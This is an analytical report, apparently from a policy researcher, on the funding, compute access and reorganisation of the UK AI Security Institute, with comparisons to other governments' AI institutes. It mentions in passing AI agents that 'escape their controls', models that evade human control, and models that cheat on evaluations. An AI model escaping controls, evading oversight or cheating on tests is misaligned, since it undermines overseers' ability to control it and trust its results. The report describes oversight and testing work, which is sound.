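The enlarged system seems to have arrived. By August, UKRI's call for first-time users, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, offered time on a machine called Zenith instead of Dawn, which earlier calls had offered. On 25 August the government added the chip company AMD to the AIRR's partners, according to the change log of its web page *AI Research Resource* (2026). Zenith is therefore probably the new Cambridge machine, with AMD chips, although the page still named Dawn.

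The team behind Isambard-AI wants to build a bigger successor in a field opposite the current supercomputer, but Olson wrote in December 2026 that the team was still seeking funding.

### Funding from 2023 to 2026

The government has announced, cancelled and revived much of its supercomputer programme within three years. In the March 2023 Budget it set aside about £900 million, of which £100 million was for the AIRR. The rest was mainly for an "exascale" supercomputer, which can perform a quintillion precise calculations per second. Ministers later chose Edinburgh as the preferred location for this machine.

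At the AI summit that November, Michelle Donelan tripled the AIRR's funding to £300 million, which paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn. Later that month, Chancellor Jeremy Hunt used the Autumn Statement to announce a further £500 million for AI computing.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 cancelled £1.3 billion of this the following month, including £800 million for Edinburgh and the additional £500 million for the AIRR. Ministers said the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. Salmon recalls that the two parties argued about this for a long time. The AIRR kept its original £300 million, so work at Bristol continued.

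In the June 2025 Spending Review, the government restored most of the funding for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reported up to £750 million for the supercomputer and money for a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR. A month later, DSIT gave the expansion more than £1 billion.

| Date | Edinburgh supercomputer | AI Research Resource |
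|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About £800 million | £100 million |
| November 2023 | No change | £300 million, then a further £500 million |
| August 2024 | £800 million cancelled | £500 million cancelled |
| June and July 2025 | Up to £750 million | Over £1 billion for expansion |

The twentyfold target means going from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The first phase cost about £250 million by Salmon's figure, or £12 million per AI exaFLOPS. If the expansion costs £1 billion, the extra 399 AI exaFLOPS must cost about £2.5 million each. The plan therefore depends on chips that deliver nearly five times as much speed for the money. That is possible because chips improve quickly, but some of the apparent gain may come from counting even less precise calculations.

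Most of the new capacity is still to come. DSIT expected investment to increase gradually and exceed £300 million in 2029, so the largest purchases are probably years away. The department planned to open the Edinburgh machine in 2027, but EPCC, the university centre that will run it, was still helping to choose a supplier in autumn 2026 and expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

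### What the £1.5 billion includes

On its website in June 2026, the AI Security Institute counted both the AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme" towards the £1.5 billion, but it did not break the figure down.

The wording suggests that the claim dates from before the cancellations of August 2024. The exascale programme was the one that Labour cancelled, and the government now refers to the Edinburgh machine as the new national supercomputer. The sum also fits the plans of late 2023:

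£800 million + £300 million + £500 million = £1.6 billion

If this is the source of the figure, ministers cancelled more than four-fifths of that money in 2024. The new plans bring the total back above £1.5 billion, with up to £750 million for Edinburgh and over £1 billion for the AIRR. The claim is therefore defensible as a description of planned spending, but a reader could easily take it to mean machines that AISI can already use.

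The government's guidance page puts total investment in the working machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn, at about £350 million by 2030, less than a quarter of £1.5 billion. That figure includes money the government had not yet spent in 2026.

AISI also shares these machines with hundreds of other projects. Suppose Isambard-AI lasts for five years and AISI uses a tenth of it. Spreading the £225 million purchase price evenly gives:

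£225 million ÷ 5 years × 10% = £4.5 million a year

Electricity and operating staff would add to this, but the benefit would still be a small fraction of £1.5 billion. It would be useful to AISI, equal to another 7.5% of its £60 million research budget. Adding the whole £1.5 billion to AISI's budget would be a mistake, because it would make the budget look about 26 times as large as it is and would mix the cost of building shared machines over several years with one organisation's annual budget.

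The claim may also overstate AISI's rights at Edinburgh. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT guaranteed AISI compute as part of its new rules for sharing out the AIRR. Those rules do not mention the Edinburgh machine, which is a separate service, mainly for scientific modelling and simulation, and accounts for nearly half of the money in the current plans.

### Share, queue and use

Users of a shared supercomputer submit jobs to a queue, and software starts each job when enough chips are free. The operator can move certain users' jobs ahead of others. It can also reserve chips for those users, which makes their access more certain but leaves the chips idle when they have nothing to run.

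In November 2023 UKRI announced that the Taskforce, which became AISI, would have "priority access" to the AIRR, but did not explain how this would work. In July 2025 DSIT promised a "dedicated track" for AISI and another for the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. Each body was to receive "sustained capacity" and decide how to use it, so AISI does not have to compete with universities in calls for proposals.

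It is unclear how much of the AIRR the institute receives. DSIT's allocation rules did not specify the size of AISI's track, or what would happen if both units needed the machine at the same time. AISI's website does not give its share, its place in the queue or the number of hours it has used, and the government's June 2026 guidance lists only the routes open to outside applicants.

The limits for other users give some sense of scale. According to the guidance, first-time users can have up to 10,000 chip-hours and small companies up to 20,000. Larger projects could apply for up to 150,000 until January 2026. A newer call, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offers up to 1.4 million. Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

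| Use | Chip-hours | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative AISI test campaign | 16,000 | 0.03% |
| First-time user | Up to 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Small company | Up to 20,000 | 0.04% |
| Larger project, until January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Project in the newer open call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 0.1% to 2.9% |
| Company backed by the Sovereign AI Unit | Up to 1 million | 2.1% |

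AISI could do a lot of testing with a small share of Isambard-AI. A 1% share, or 477,000 chip-hours a year, would be enough for about 30 campaigns like the one above, but only eight sets of the training experiments. AISI's compute needs therefore depend heavily on how many models it trains and how long the agents in its tests run.

Competition for the machines is growing. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups requested more than 67 million chip-hours within three months of the scheme's launch, about 1.4 times Isambard-AI's total annual capacity. Applicants have reason to ask for more than they need, and many will get nothing, but the Sovereign AI Unit announced in June 2026 that it would double the compute available to its companies.

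London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity in its first phase, when 43 universities used it for 414 projects. But it also saw signs that the machines were beginning to limit demand, particularly because of the Sovereign AI scheme, according to Salmon. As the machines fill up, a guaranteed share becomes more useful to AISI but harder for the government to honour, since start-ups and universities can't use the chips reserved for AISI.

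The planned expansion may not end the shortage. Salmon describes a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand for AI computing will grow from 33–40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Demand would grow about 28 to 33 times, while the AIRR would grow twentyfold. The forecast is very uncertain, and most of this demand will go to private data centres, but it gives little reason to expect spare capacity on free public machines.

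### Cloud services and compute for grantees

AISI can also rent computing from commercial cloud companies. This often suits agent tests, which consist of thousands of separate attempts that do not have to run in the same building. Training a large model requires chips that constantly exchange data over very fast connections, as they can in a supercomputer. DSIT likewise kept purpose-built supercomputers for training in its roadmap, and planned to add cloud services for running models and for sudden increases in demand.

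The AIRR is becoming partly a cloud service. In its January 2026 progress report, DSIT earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, and in July the government added a call for cloud access to its web page *AI Research Resource* (2026). If AISI's dedicated track includes this capacity, the institute may be able to run more of its agent tests without paying for them. DSIT did not address this in its allocation rules.

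It is unclear how much AISI spends on commercial cloud services. This is hard to work out from contract notices because AISI does not buy under its own name. For example, Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the buyer as a commercial team that DSIT shared with the energy department. That contract was for outside research and testing, so its value should not count as cloud spending. A department-wide contract that does not mention AISI could easily cover its cloud services.

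AISI's budget sets a rough upper limit on its cloud spending. Unless another DSIT budget pays for cloud services, they have to come out of the £21 million to £30 million left after staff and grants, which also has to cover outside testers and equipment. At £2 per chip-hour, £1 million would buy 500,000 chip-hours, slightly more than 1% of Isambard-AI for a year. AISI could therefore replace a small share of the supercomputer with rented chips at a reasonable cost, but a large share would be harder to replace, since renting the equivalent of a tenth of the machine would cost about £9.5 million a year.

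AISI's grantees have their own sources of computing, including up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits for the Alignment Project. Split equally among the project's 60 awards, the full £5 million would come to about £83,000 each, or some 42,000 chip-hours at £2 an hour. This would be enough to test an open model several times, but not to train many models. The number of hours may be lower, because large cloud companies often charge more than £2.

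Researchers in Britain can also apply to the AIRR directly. The largest awards in UKRI's newer call are 1.4 million chip-hours, which would cost £2.8 million to rent at the same price. That is several times the average Alignment Project grant. But the awards include no money for salaries, and the call gives priority to fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research. A safety researcher would have to qualify under its broader heading of "AI-driven research".

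### Access after July 2026

AISI and the AIRR belonged to the same department until July 2026, when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for the AIRR appears to have gone to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That department published the London Economics evaluation and commissioned the Technopolis forecast, as Salmon reported in November. The universities still operate the machines, and UKRI handles applications from outside users.

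The government does not appear to have announced any change to AISI's access. The July 2025 guarantee was government policy and did not lapse when DSIT was broken up. But, like the 2023 funding pledge, it was only in a command paper, so the new department could reduce AISI's share without a public decision.

The move may weaken AISI's position in a dispute over capacity. Before July, one permanent secretary was responsible for both AISI and the supercomputers and could settle a disagreement within the department. The Cabinet Office now has to negotiate with a department whose main concerns include businesses and university researchers, the AIRR's other large groups of users. But the Cabinet Office works closely with the Prime Minister, which could help AISI if it needed the machines urgently. In the roadmap, DSIT also reserved the right to use the AIRR to respond quickly to security emergencies,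 and AISI would be an obvious user in a crisis involving AI.

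## Pressure on government spending, 2024 to 2026

Between the general election of July 2024 and the Budget of October 2026, ministers ordered two rounds of savings in government running costs, reviewed every department's spending from scratch, abolished DSIT and absorbed a large rise in debt interest. Any of these could have reduced AISI's funding, but the published figures show only one cut. In the Spending Review of June 2025, ministers set its research budget at £60 million a year instead of £66 million. In October 2026 the Chancellor promised it another £120 million.

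### The savings drive after the 2024 election

On 29 July 2024 the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told MPs that departments were on course to spend about £22 billion more that year than the previous government had planned. She announced savings of £5.5 billion in 2024-25 and about £8 billion the year after. Departments had to stop non-essential spending on consultants and cut their administration costs by 2%.

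AISI looked vulnerable to cuts. It was less than a year old, no law protected it, and some of its money came from other departments that now needed to find savings. The Conservatives had promised it funding to 2030, but the new ministers were cancelling Conservative promises, including £1.3 billion for supercomputers.

AISI's work continued despite the savings drive. DSIT was still using exceptions to the normal hiring rules to recruit technical staff for AISI in August 2024, and the Systemic AI Safety Grants opened that October with £4 million. If the savings drive affected AISI, it most likely stopped two plans from May 2024, which were to open a San Francisco office and to increase the grants to £8.5 million. Neither seems to have happened, though AISI has not linked either to the savings drive. DSIT never published AISI's budget for 2024-25, so a small cut during that year is also possible.

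The administration savings are very unlikely to have hurt AISI. DSIT moved £4.9 million of AISI's money from administration to capital that year, and a 2% saving on that sum would be £98,000, less than the estimated annual cost of an average staff member. The move also took the £4.9 million out of the category Reeves wanted departments to cut, though DSIT's stated reason was to correct the classification.

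### Running costs and staff numbers in 2025

In March 2025 Reeves asked departments to cut their administration budgets by 15% by the end of the decade. She expected the civil service, which employed more than half a million people, to lose about 10,000 posts.

AISI kept hiring after Reeves's announcement. DSIT reported 15 temporary AISI appointments at director-level grade or pay between April and October 2025, and by spring 2026 the technical team had passed 100. The limits applied to administration, but most of AISI's money was for research. Even if AISI had £6 million a year for administration, which is probably too high, a 15% cut would be £900,000, equal to 1.5% of its £60 million research budget.

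The indirect effects could be larger. AISI relies on its parent department's finance, personnel and purchasing teams, which do depend on the administration budget. If those teams shrink, hiring and contracting may take longer, and AISI would have trouble competing for staff with companies that make job offers within a week.

The Spending Review that June was a harder test because departments had to justify all their spending, not only changes to the previous year's budget. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) called it the first such "zero-based" review in nearly 18 years. Ministers prioritised security, health and the economy. They confirmed that defence spending would rise to 2.6% of national income from 2027, and gave the intelligence agencies an extra £600 million in real terms.

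AISI had put "Security" in its name four months earlier, and Peter Kyle had presented the change as part of a focus on national security. A 2025 ministerial letter from DSIT also described AISI's work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AISI and the laboratory assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of advanced AI, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Despite these links to national security, AISI's budget fell by 9% in cash terms, while the intelligence agencies received an increase.

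### How AISI moved to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. In its last annual report, published a week earlier, DSIT had called AISI the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Responsibility for science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the culture department.

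A British prime minister can do this very quickly. In continental European countries, the law fixes the shape of ministries and a similar change might take years (Kattel, 2026, *The Moving Ministry*). AISI was especially easy to move because it had no legal powers, board or accounts of its own.

The government did not give a budget or staff number for the transfer in its fact sheet. In such moves, the two departments usually agree on what the unit costs, including a share of support services. The Treasury then moves that sum from one department's spending limit to the other's, and Parliament approves the change in the next Estimate, which for AISI will probably be the Supplementary Estimate in early 2027. Once the departments have restated their figures, the whole £60 million for 2026-27, including what AISI spent before July, should appear under the Cabinet Office.

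Support services are the hardest part to divide because DSIT's plans had a separate line for AISI's research budget but not for its share of offices, personnel staff and lawyers. If the Cabinet Office received too little money for these services, AISI might have to pay for some of them from its research budget.

Staff normally keep their jobs, grades, pay and pensions, since civil servants work for the Crown, not a particular department. AISI's unusual terms may have complicated the transfer. It had arranged its technical allowance and special permission to hire quickly while part of DSIT, so the Cabinet Office presumably had to take over both.

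### What the reorganisation cost

Setting up a new or medium-sized merged department costs about £15 million, and the lost productivity costs far more, according to Institute for Government figures in 虎嗅网's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the break-up of DSIT. The same account says an earlier business department took two years to work normally after a merger. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* quotes the Institute for Government's 2010 verdict that such changes are "always costly" and usually poorly managed.

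There is no separate estimate for AISI, but its pay bill indicates the scale. If 200 staff cost £23.6 million a year and each lost two weeks of work to the move, the lost time would be worth about £0.9 million. If each lost two months, it would be worth £3.9 million, or 6.5% of the research budget.

The real loss was probably nearer the lower figure, because AISI moved as a whole and its researchers could carry on with the same colleagues and tests. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office (2026) reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that AISI was already evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with AI companies and the US government. The summer was harder for managers, as AISI was changing both its director and its chief technology officer at about the same time.

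### The case for the move

Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, defended the transfer by saying that AI's scale required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. AISI's findings can matter to the health service, the armed forces, the police and the banks, and a unit close to the Prime Minister should find it easier to get all of them to act than a unit in the science department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* also argued that the Cabinet Office changes gave AI a stronger place at the centre of government.

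The history of GDS offers some support for this argument. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that GDS's early success in the 2010s depended on the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments comply. But GDS now belongs to the culture department, which Ball describes as traditionally having little political clout. AISI could just as easily lose its place at the centre of government under this prime minister or a later one.

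AISI also has an ally in Oliver Ilott, who ran it for two years and now heads the new AI Taskforce in the Prime Minister's office. His support may help AISI more in a funding dispute than any formal reporting line would, though it depends on him staying in the job.

Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who said DSIT suffered from low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress on important policies. Anyone who shared that view would think AISI had less to lose by leaving the department.

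### The case against it

Many of the critics objected to the timing. In the Institute for Government's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop called it short-termism to break up a department just after the hard work of establishing it. In the Lords, one peer called the change a "phenomenal waste of time" and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October.

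Others worried about who would be in charge. After DSIT's break-up, the culture department ran the government's AI incubator, the business department dealt with AI adoption and emerging technologies, and the centre of government had AISI and the AI Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet, but Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* complained that he now answered to two departments. Ball questioned how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day. In Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah said the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give DSIT's work the attention it needed.

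These criticisms are strongest for science funding and digital services, which now compete with trade or broadcasting for a minister's time. They apply less to AISI, whose new department had just made AI one of its priorities. AISI's main problem is that it depends on other departments. The business department appears to control the supercomputers AISI uses, and several departments would have to act on its warnings about, for example, hospital software.

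The transfer does not appear to have hurt AISI's budget so far, and may have helped it. Ministers announced no cut when they moved AISI, and three months later they promised it more money.

### The Budget of October 2026

Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up government borrowing costs when John Healey, Burnham's Chancellor, prepared his first Budget, and the official forecaster expected debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it had forecast in the spring, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). Healey ruled out broad tax rises and absorbed the cost by using some of the government's margin against its fiscal rules. That left a margin of £15 billion in 2029-30 under the rule that day-to-day spending must not exceed revenue, and £24 billion under the rule on debt.

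On 24 October, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI. Ministers want AISI to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. The money is for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards for reducing the risks. Standards could make AISI more influential, because other regulators or governments could adopt them, but companies could still ignore them unless Parliament made them binding.

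The award was part of a package worth more than £700 million, by the count of Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, of which AISI's share is about a sixth. These were its main items:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory to detect biological threats, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
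| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence with AI agents, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their controls |
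| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10 million a year | Preparing for changes in employment |

The package also included chip design in Edinburgh and an AI training centre in Manchester.

Some of the new bodies will work on problems that AISI already studies. The overlap is clearest with the National Agentic Security Unit, because AISI tests whether models can evade human control and was already planning with the National Cyber Security Centre for incidents involving AI agents. It would be sensible for AISI to study agents' capabilities before release and for the new unit to monitor their behaviour afterwards. The two would still compete for the same few specialists, and AISI might lose some staff to the new unit.

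### Whether the £120 million is new

"Additional" most naturally means that AISI gets the £120 million on top of its £240 million settlement, though the money may come from elsewhere in government. Healey promised that all the policies in the Budget were fully funded, so ministers had to find the £120 million from taxes, savings or existing budgets.

One possible source of AISI's £120 million is the £3.1 billion of research money that DSIT had not yet allocated in October 2025. The award would take less than 4% of that, and would increase AISI's funding without increasing the total for British research. Healey could also have provided new funds from outside the research budget.

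### AISI's budget with the extra money

HM Treasury announced the £120 million without saying what period it covers, so AISI's new annual budget can only be estimated. The two scenarios below assume equal yearly payments that end with the current settlement in March 2030.

| | Scenario A: three years from April 2027 | Scenario B: four years from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money per year | £40 million | £30 million |
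| Research budget in 2026-27 | £60 million | £90 million |
| Research budget from 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £100 million a year | £90 million a year |
| Increase over £60 million | 67% | 50% |
| Value in 2029-30 at 2025-26 prices, with 2% inflation | £92.4 million | £83.1 million |
| Total for the four years | £360 million | £360 million |

Scenario A is more likely. The financial year was more than half over when the Treasury announced the money, and AISI would struggle to spend another £30 million by the end of March. A shorter period would mean a bigger annual increase. Over two years, for example, an extra £60 million a year would double AISI's budget to £120 million, but the budget would then return to £60 million unless ministers renewed the money.

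In either scenario, the award is much larger than the 2025 cut. Maintaining the purchasing power of the old £66 million for four years would have taken about £37 million more than the settlement provided. The remaining £83 million of the award would pay for growth.

AISI may struggle to grow that fast. If it spent 39% of an extra £40 million on staff, the share in the earlier estimate of its pay bill, it could employ about 130 more people at an average cost of £118,000. If half of them were technical staff, AISI would need nearly two years to recruit them at its past rate of about three a month. It could spend money faster on computing, grants and outside testers, or raise its technical allowance to attract people sooner.

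The plans could also change before 2030, because Burnham's government has promised a ten-year plan and another spending review. Ministers could use either to extend the £120 million or to count it against AISI's next settlement.

### Why ministers raised the budget

Growing alarm about AI best explains the timing of the award. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked it to recent security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put pressure on governments to act. Narayan raised similar concerns in a speech on 12 October, telling AI companies to listen when their scientists warned of serious dangers and not to release systems whose risks they could not control. He also announced work on reporting serious incidents and near misses. Twelve days later, the Treasury listed AISI's funding under the heading "AI Security", alongside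 cyber defence and biological threats.

AISI also costs little. An extra £40 million a year is roughly one day's worth of the £14 billion rise in annual debt interest, and cutting the award would have made no visible difference to the public finances. But AISI was just as small in June 2025, when ministers reduced its budget. Its low cost made an increase affordable but does not explain why ministers chose one.

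The type of spending may also have helped. Most of AISI's money counts as capital, which largely kept it out of the administration savings of 2024 and 2025. If the £120 million is also for research, it does not count against the rule on day-to-day spending, where Healey had less room. The government would still have to borrow the money or find it elsewhere.

AISI survived because successive governments supported it. Rishi Sunak's government founded it and reported on its progress in the March 2024 Budget package, *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*. Keir Starmer's Labour government cancelled Sunak's supercomputers a few months later but kept AISI and renamed it. Burnham's government abolished DSIT but moved AISI into the centre of government. A new minister therefore had little to gain by attacking it. Starmer's ministers still trimmed its budget,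 so this support explains AISI's survival better than its growth.

The effect of the security remit is harder to judge. In 2025 AISI already had its security name and partners and did much of the same work, but its funding fell while the intelligence agencies' funding rose. By October 2026 ministers could point to actual incidents, and AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates national security. The remit probably mattered more once the threat seemed immediate. The move may also have helped, but it came only three months before the award, during the public alarm over AI, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the alarm.

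## Comparison with other governments' institutes and with AI companies

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, New York Times, 2026) calls AISI one of the largest and best-funded government AI safety teams in the world. The evidence supports this description better than the common claim that AISI is the largest. AISI's yearly budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, but the European Union's AI Office is closer to it in staff size and has legal powers that AISI lacks.

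Satariano and Mozur compared £360 million (about $480 million) of British government money with the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive in 2026. The resulting ratio of 48 to 1 overstates the annual gap, because the American figure covers one year and the British figure must cover several. They gave no breakdown of the £360 million. It cannot include the Chancellor's £120 million, which came five months after the feature, but it equals six years at £60 million. They also put AISI's staff at roughly 100, half the total that AISI reported a month later, so they probably counted only technical staff.

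AISI's £60 million research budget for 2026-27 is worth $80 million at the feature's exchange rate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

### The American centre's $10 million

The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

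The $10 million comes from Congress's spending agreement for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. According to the accompanying statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for the centre. The $10 million was therefore a ceiling, though later accounts often leave this out. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), for example, members of Congress wrote simply that the centre had been allocated $10 million.

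NIST's own figure is slightly higher. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million as the starting point for the next year's request. It also shows that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan for fiscal year 2026 in June, more than eight months into that year.

The centre also has a loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts at $10 million over two years. Including half of that, the centre has about $15 million for 2026, which would make AISI's budget a little over five times as large.

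Several people proposed increases during 2026:

| Amount per year | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Approved by Congress |
| $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested by the President |
| $20 million | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | In a bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 |
| $100 million | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Proposed as an amendment to the same bill, then withdrawn |

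IFP gives the President's request as $27 million, but the $28 million figure comes from NIST's budget office. The bill would only authorise spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

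The centre has support in the White House too. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Obernolte in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". But the President wanted to cut NIST's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. The House's first version restored much of the total but gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the President had asked for, so more money for the centre would probably mean less for other research.

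Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but ABC News still gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year in November.

The centre had problems besides money. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. It has still published draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 2027.

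In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that political pressure might weaken the centre's findings, while others hoped the change would bring it more attention and money. AISI also moved closer to the UK prime minister that year, but it has kept publishing and has received more money.

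### Other governments' institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, several of which had British help. For example, Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, visited Australia in 2025, and the Australian government opened its own centre the following year.

These bodies are hard to rank because they do different jobs and their governments announced their resources in different ways. For the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France, the table gives the terms on which each body began. These terms show each body's rough scale and may well have changed by 2026.

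| Body | What it is | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Research unit in the Cabinet Office | £60 million for 2026-27 before the October award; about 200 staff |
| US centre | Part of a standards agency | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, or about $15 million with the loan |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 |
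| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government institute that also funds outside research | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Office in a government technology agency, working with several ministries | Shares people and work with existing agencies |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Part of a state electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned in 2024 |
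| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research centre at a university | S$50 million for the host centre, announced in 2022 |
| France's INESIA | Network of existing public bodies | Uses its members' staff |

The EU AI Office is the hardest to compare with AISI. Its lawyers and policy specialists write guidance, demand information from companies and can seek fines, so its total staff is a poor measure of its ability to test models. AISI cannot demand information or seek fines, and can put more of its people into research. But about half of AISI's staff are not technical, so a comparison of testing teams should count only its technical staff, who number just over 100.

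INESIA's staff numbers are hard to compare because its members, which include France's cyber security agency and a large computer science institute, already employed experts before the network existed. Counting only the people who coordinate the network would greatly understate the French effort, and counting everyone at the member bodies would greatly overstate it.

Multi-year totals can mislead, as the feature's £360 million does. Canada's C$50 million averages C$10 million a year, or a little over £5 million, about a twelfth of AISI's research budget.

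### Where the claim holds

AISI is better funded than the American centre, and still would be if Congress approved the full $28 million the President requested, since AISI's £60 million is almost three times as much. An American budget of $100 million would exceed AISI's £60 million, but probably not AISI's budget once the October award is included.

The gap is much narrower for the two governments' wider work on AI. NIST's $55 million for AI research and measurement is more than two-thirds of AISI's budget, and does not include any testing that American defence, energy and intelligence agencies do themselves. A fair comparison of this wider work would also have to include other British bodies, such as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and might not show Britain spending more.

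AISI has about 200 staff, well above the numbers first planned for the EU AI Office and South Korea's institute. The EU AI Office's planned number was the closer of the two to AISI's total, and the office had two years to catch up, so AISI's lead in total staff is less certain than its lead in funding over the US institute. AISI more plausibly leads in technical staff, because testing and research are its main work.

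A worldwide comparison would also have to include China, which The New York Times lists among the countries with a similar institute. Chinese state laboratories and security agencies could easily have more people working on AI risks than AISI does, depending on which organisations are counted.

Measured against the size of the government that pays for it, AISI does even better. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That seems too high. British public spending is roughly £1.4 trillion a year and American federal spending roughly $7 trillion, which gives:

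£60 million ÷ £1.4 trillion × $7 trillion = $300 million

IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending, such as departments' budgets alone. But even $300 million is 30 times what Congress gave the centre.

The EU AI Office has far more legal power than AISI, so the claim fails on that measure. It is therefore safer to call AISI "the best-funded state institute for testing advanced AI", at least among democracies, than "the largest AI safety team".

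### AI companies and private evaluators

The leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on chips and staff. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. If Anthropic sold new shares worth 1% of that, it would raise enough money to pay for AISI's research budget for more than a century:

- $900 billion × 1% = $9 billion
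- $9 billion ÷ $80 million = about 112 years

Anthropic's valuation shows how much money it could raise for new chips without giving up much ownership, although a valuation is not a budget. The credits that OpenAI promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 are a more direct comparison. Their face value of £100 million is more than AISI's whole research budget for the year.

AI companies also pay more than AISI. Many of AISI's researchers turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

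AISI is much larger than most private evaluators. The nonprofit METR, for example, received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. The whole grant is about a fifth of AISI's research budget for one year.

Staff comparisons between AISI and METR need care because AISI employs many people who work on policy and national security. METR needs fewer such people because it does not have to brief ministers or plan for emergencies. IFP assumed six to ten technical staff for each support worker and called this typical of organisations such as METR and AISI, but only about half of AISI's staff are technical. IFP probably counted only operations and management staff as support workers, and left out those working on policy and national security.

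### Is AISI large enough?

Critics of AISI's size start from the pace of AI development. Leung told The New York Times that she was kept awake at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it. Each new model needs fresh tests. IFP describes evaluators trying many combinations of tools and instructions to find the most a model can do, then reading hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it cheated or whether a question was faulty. A company can release several models in a year, and AISI has to keep up with several companies.

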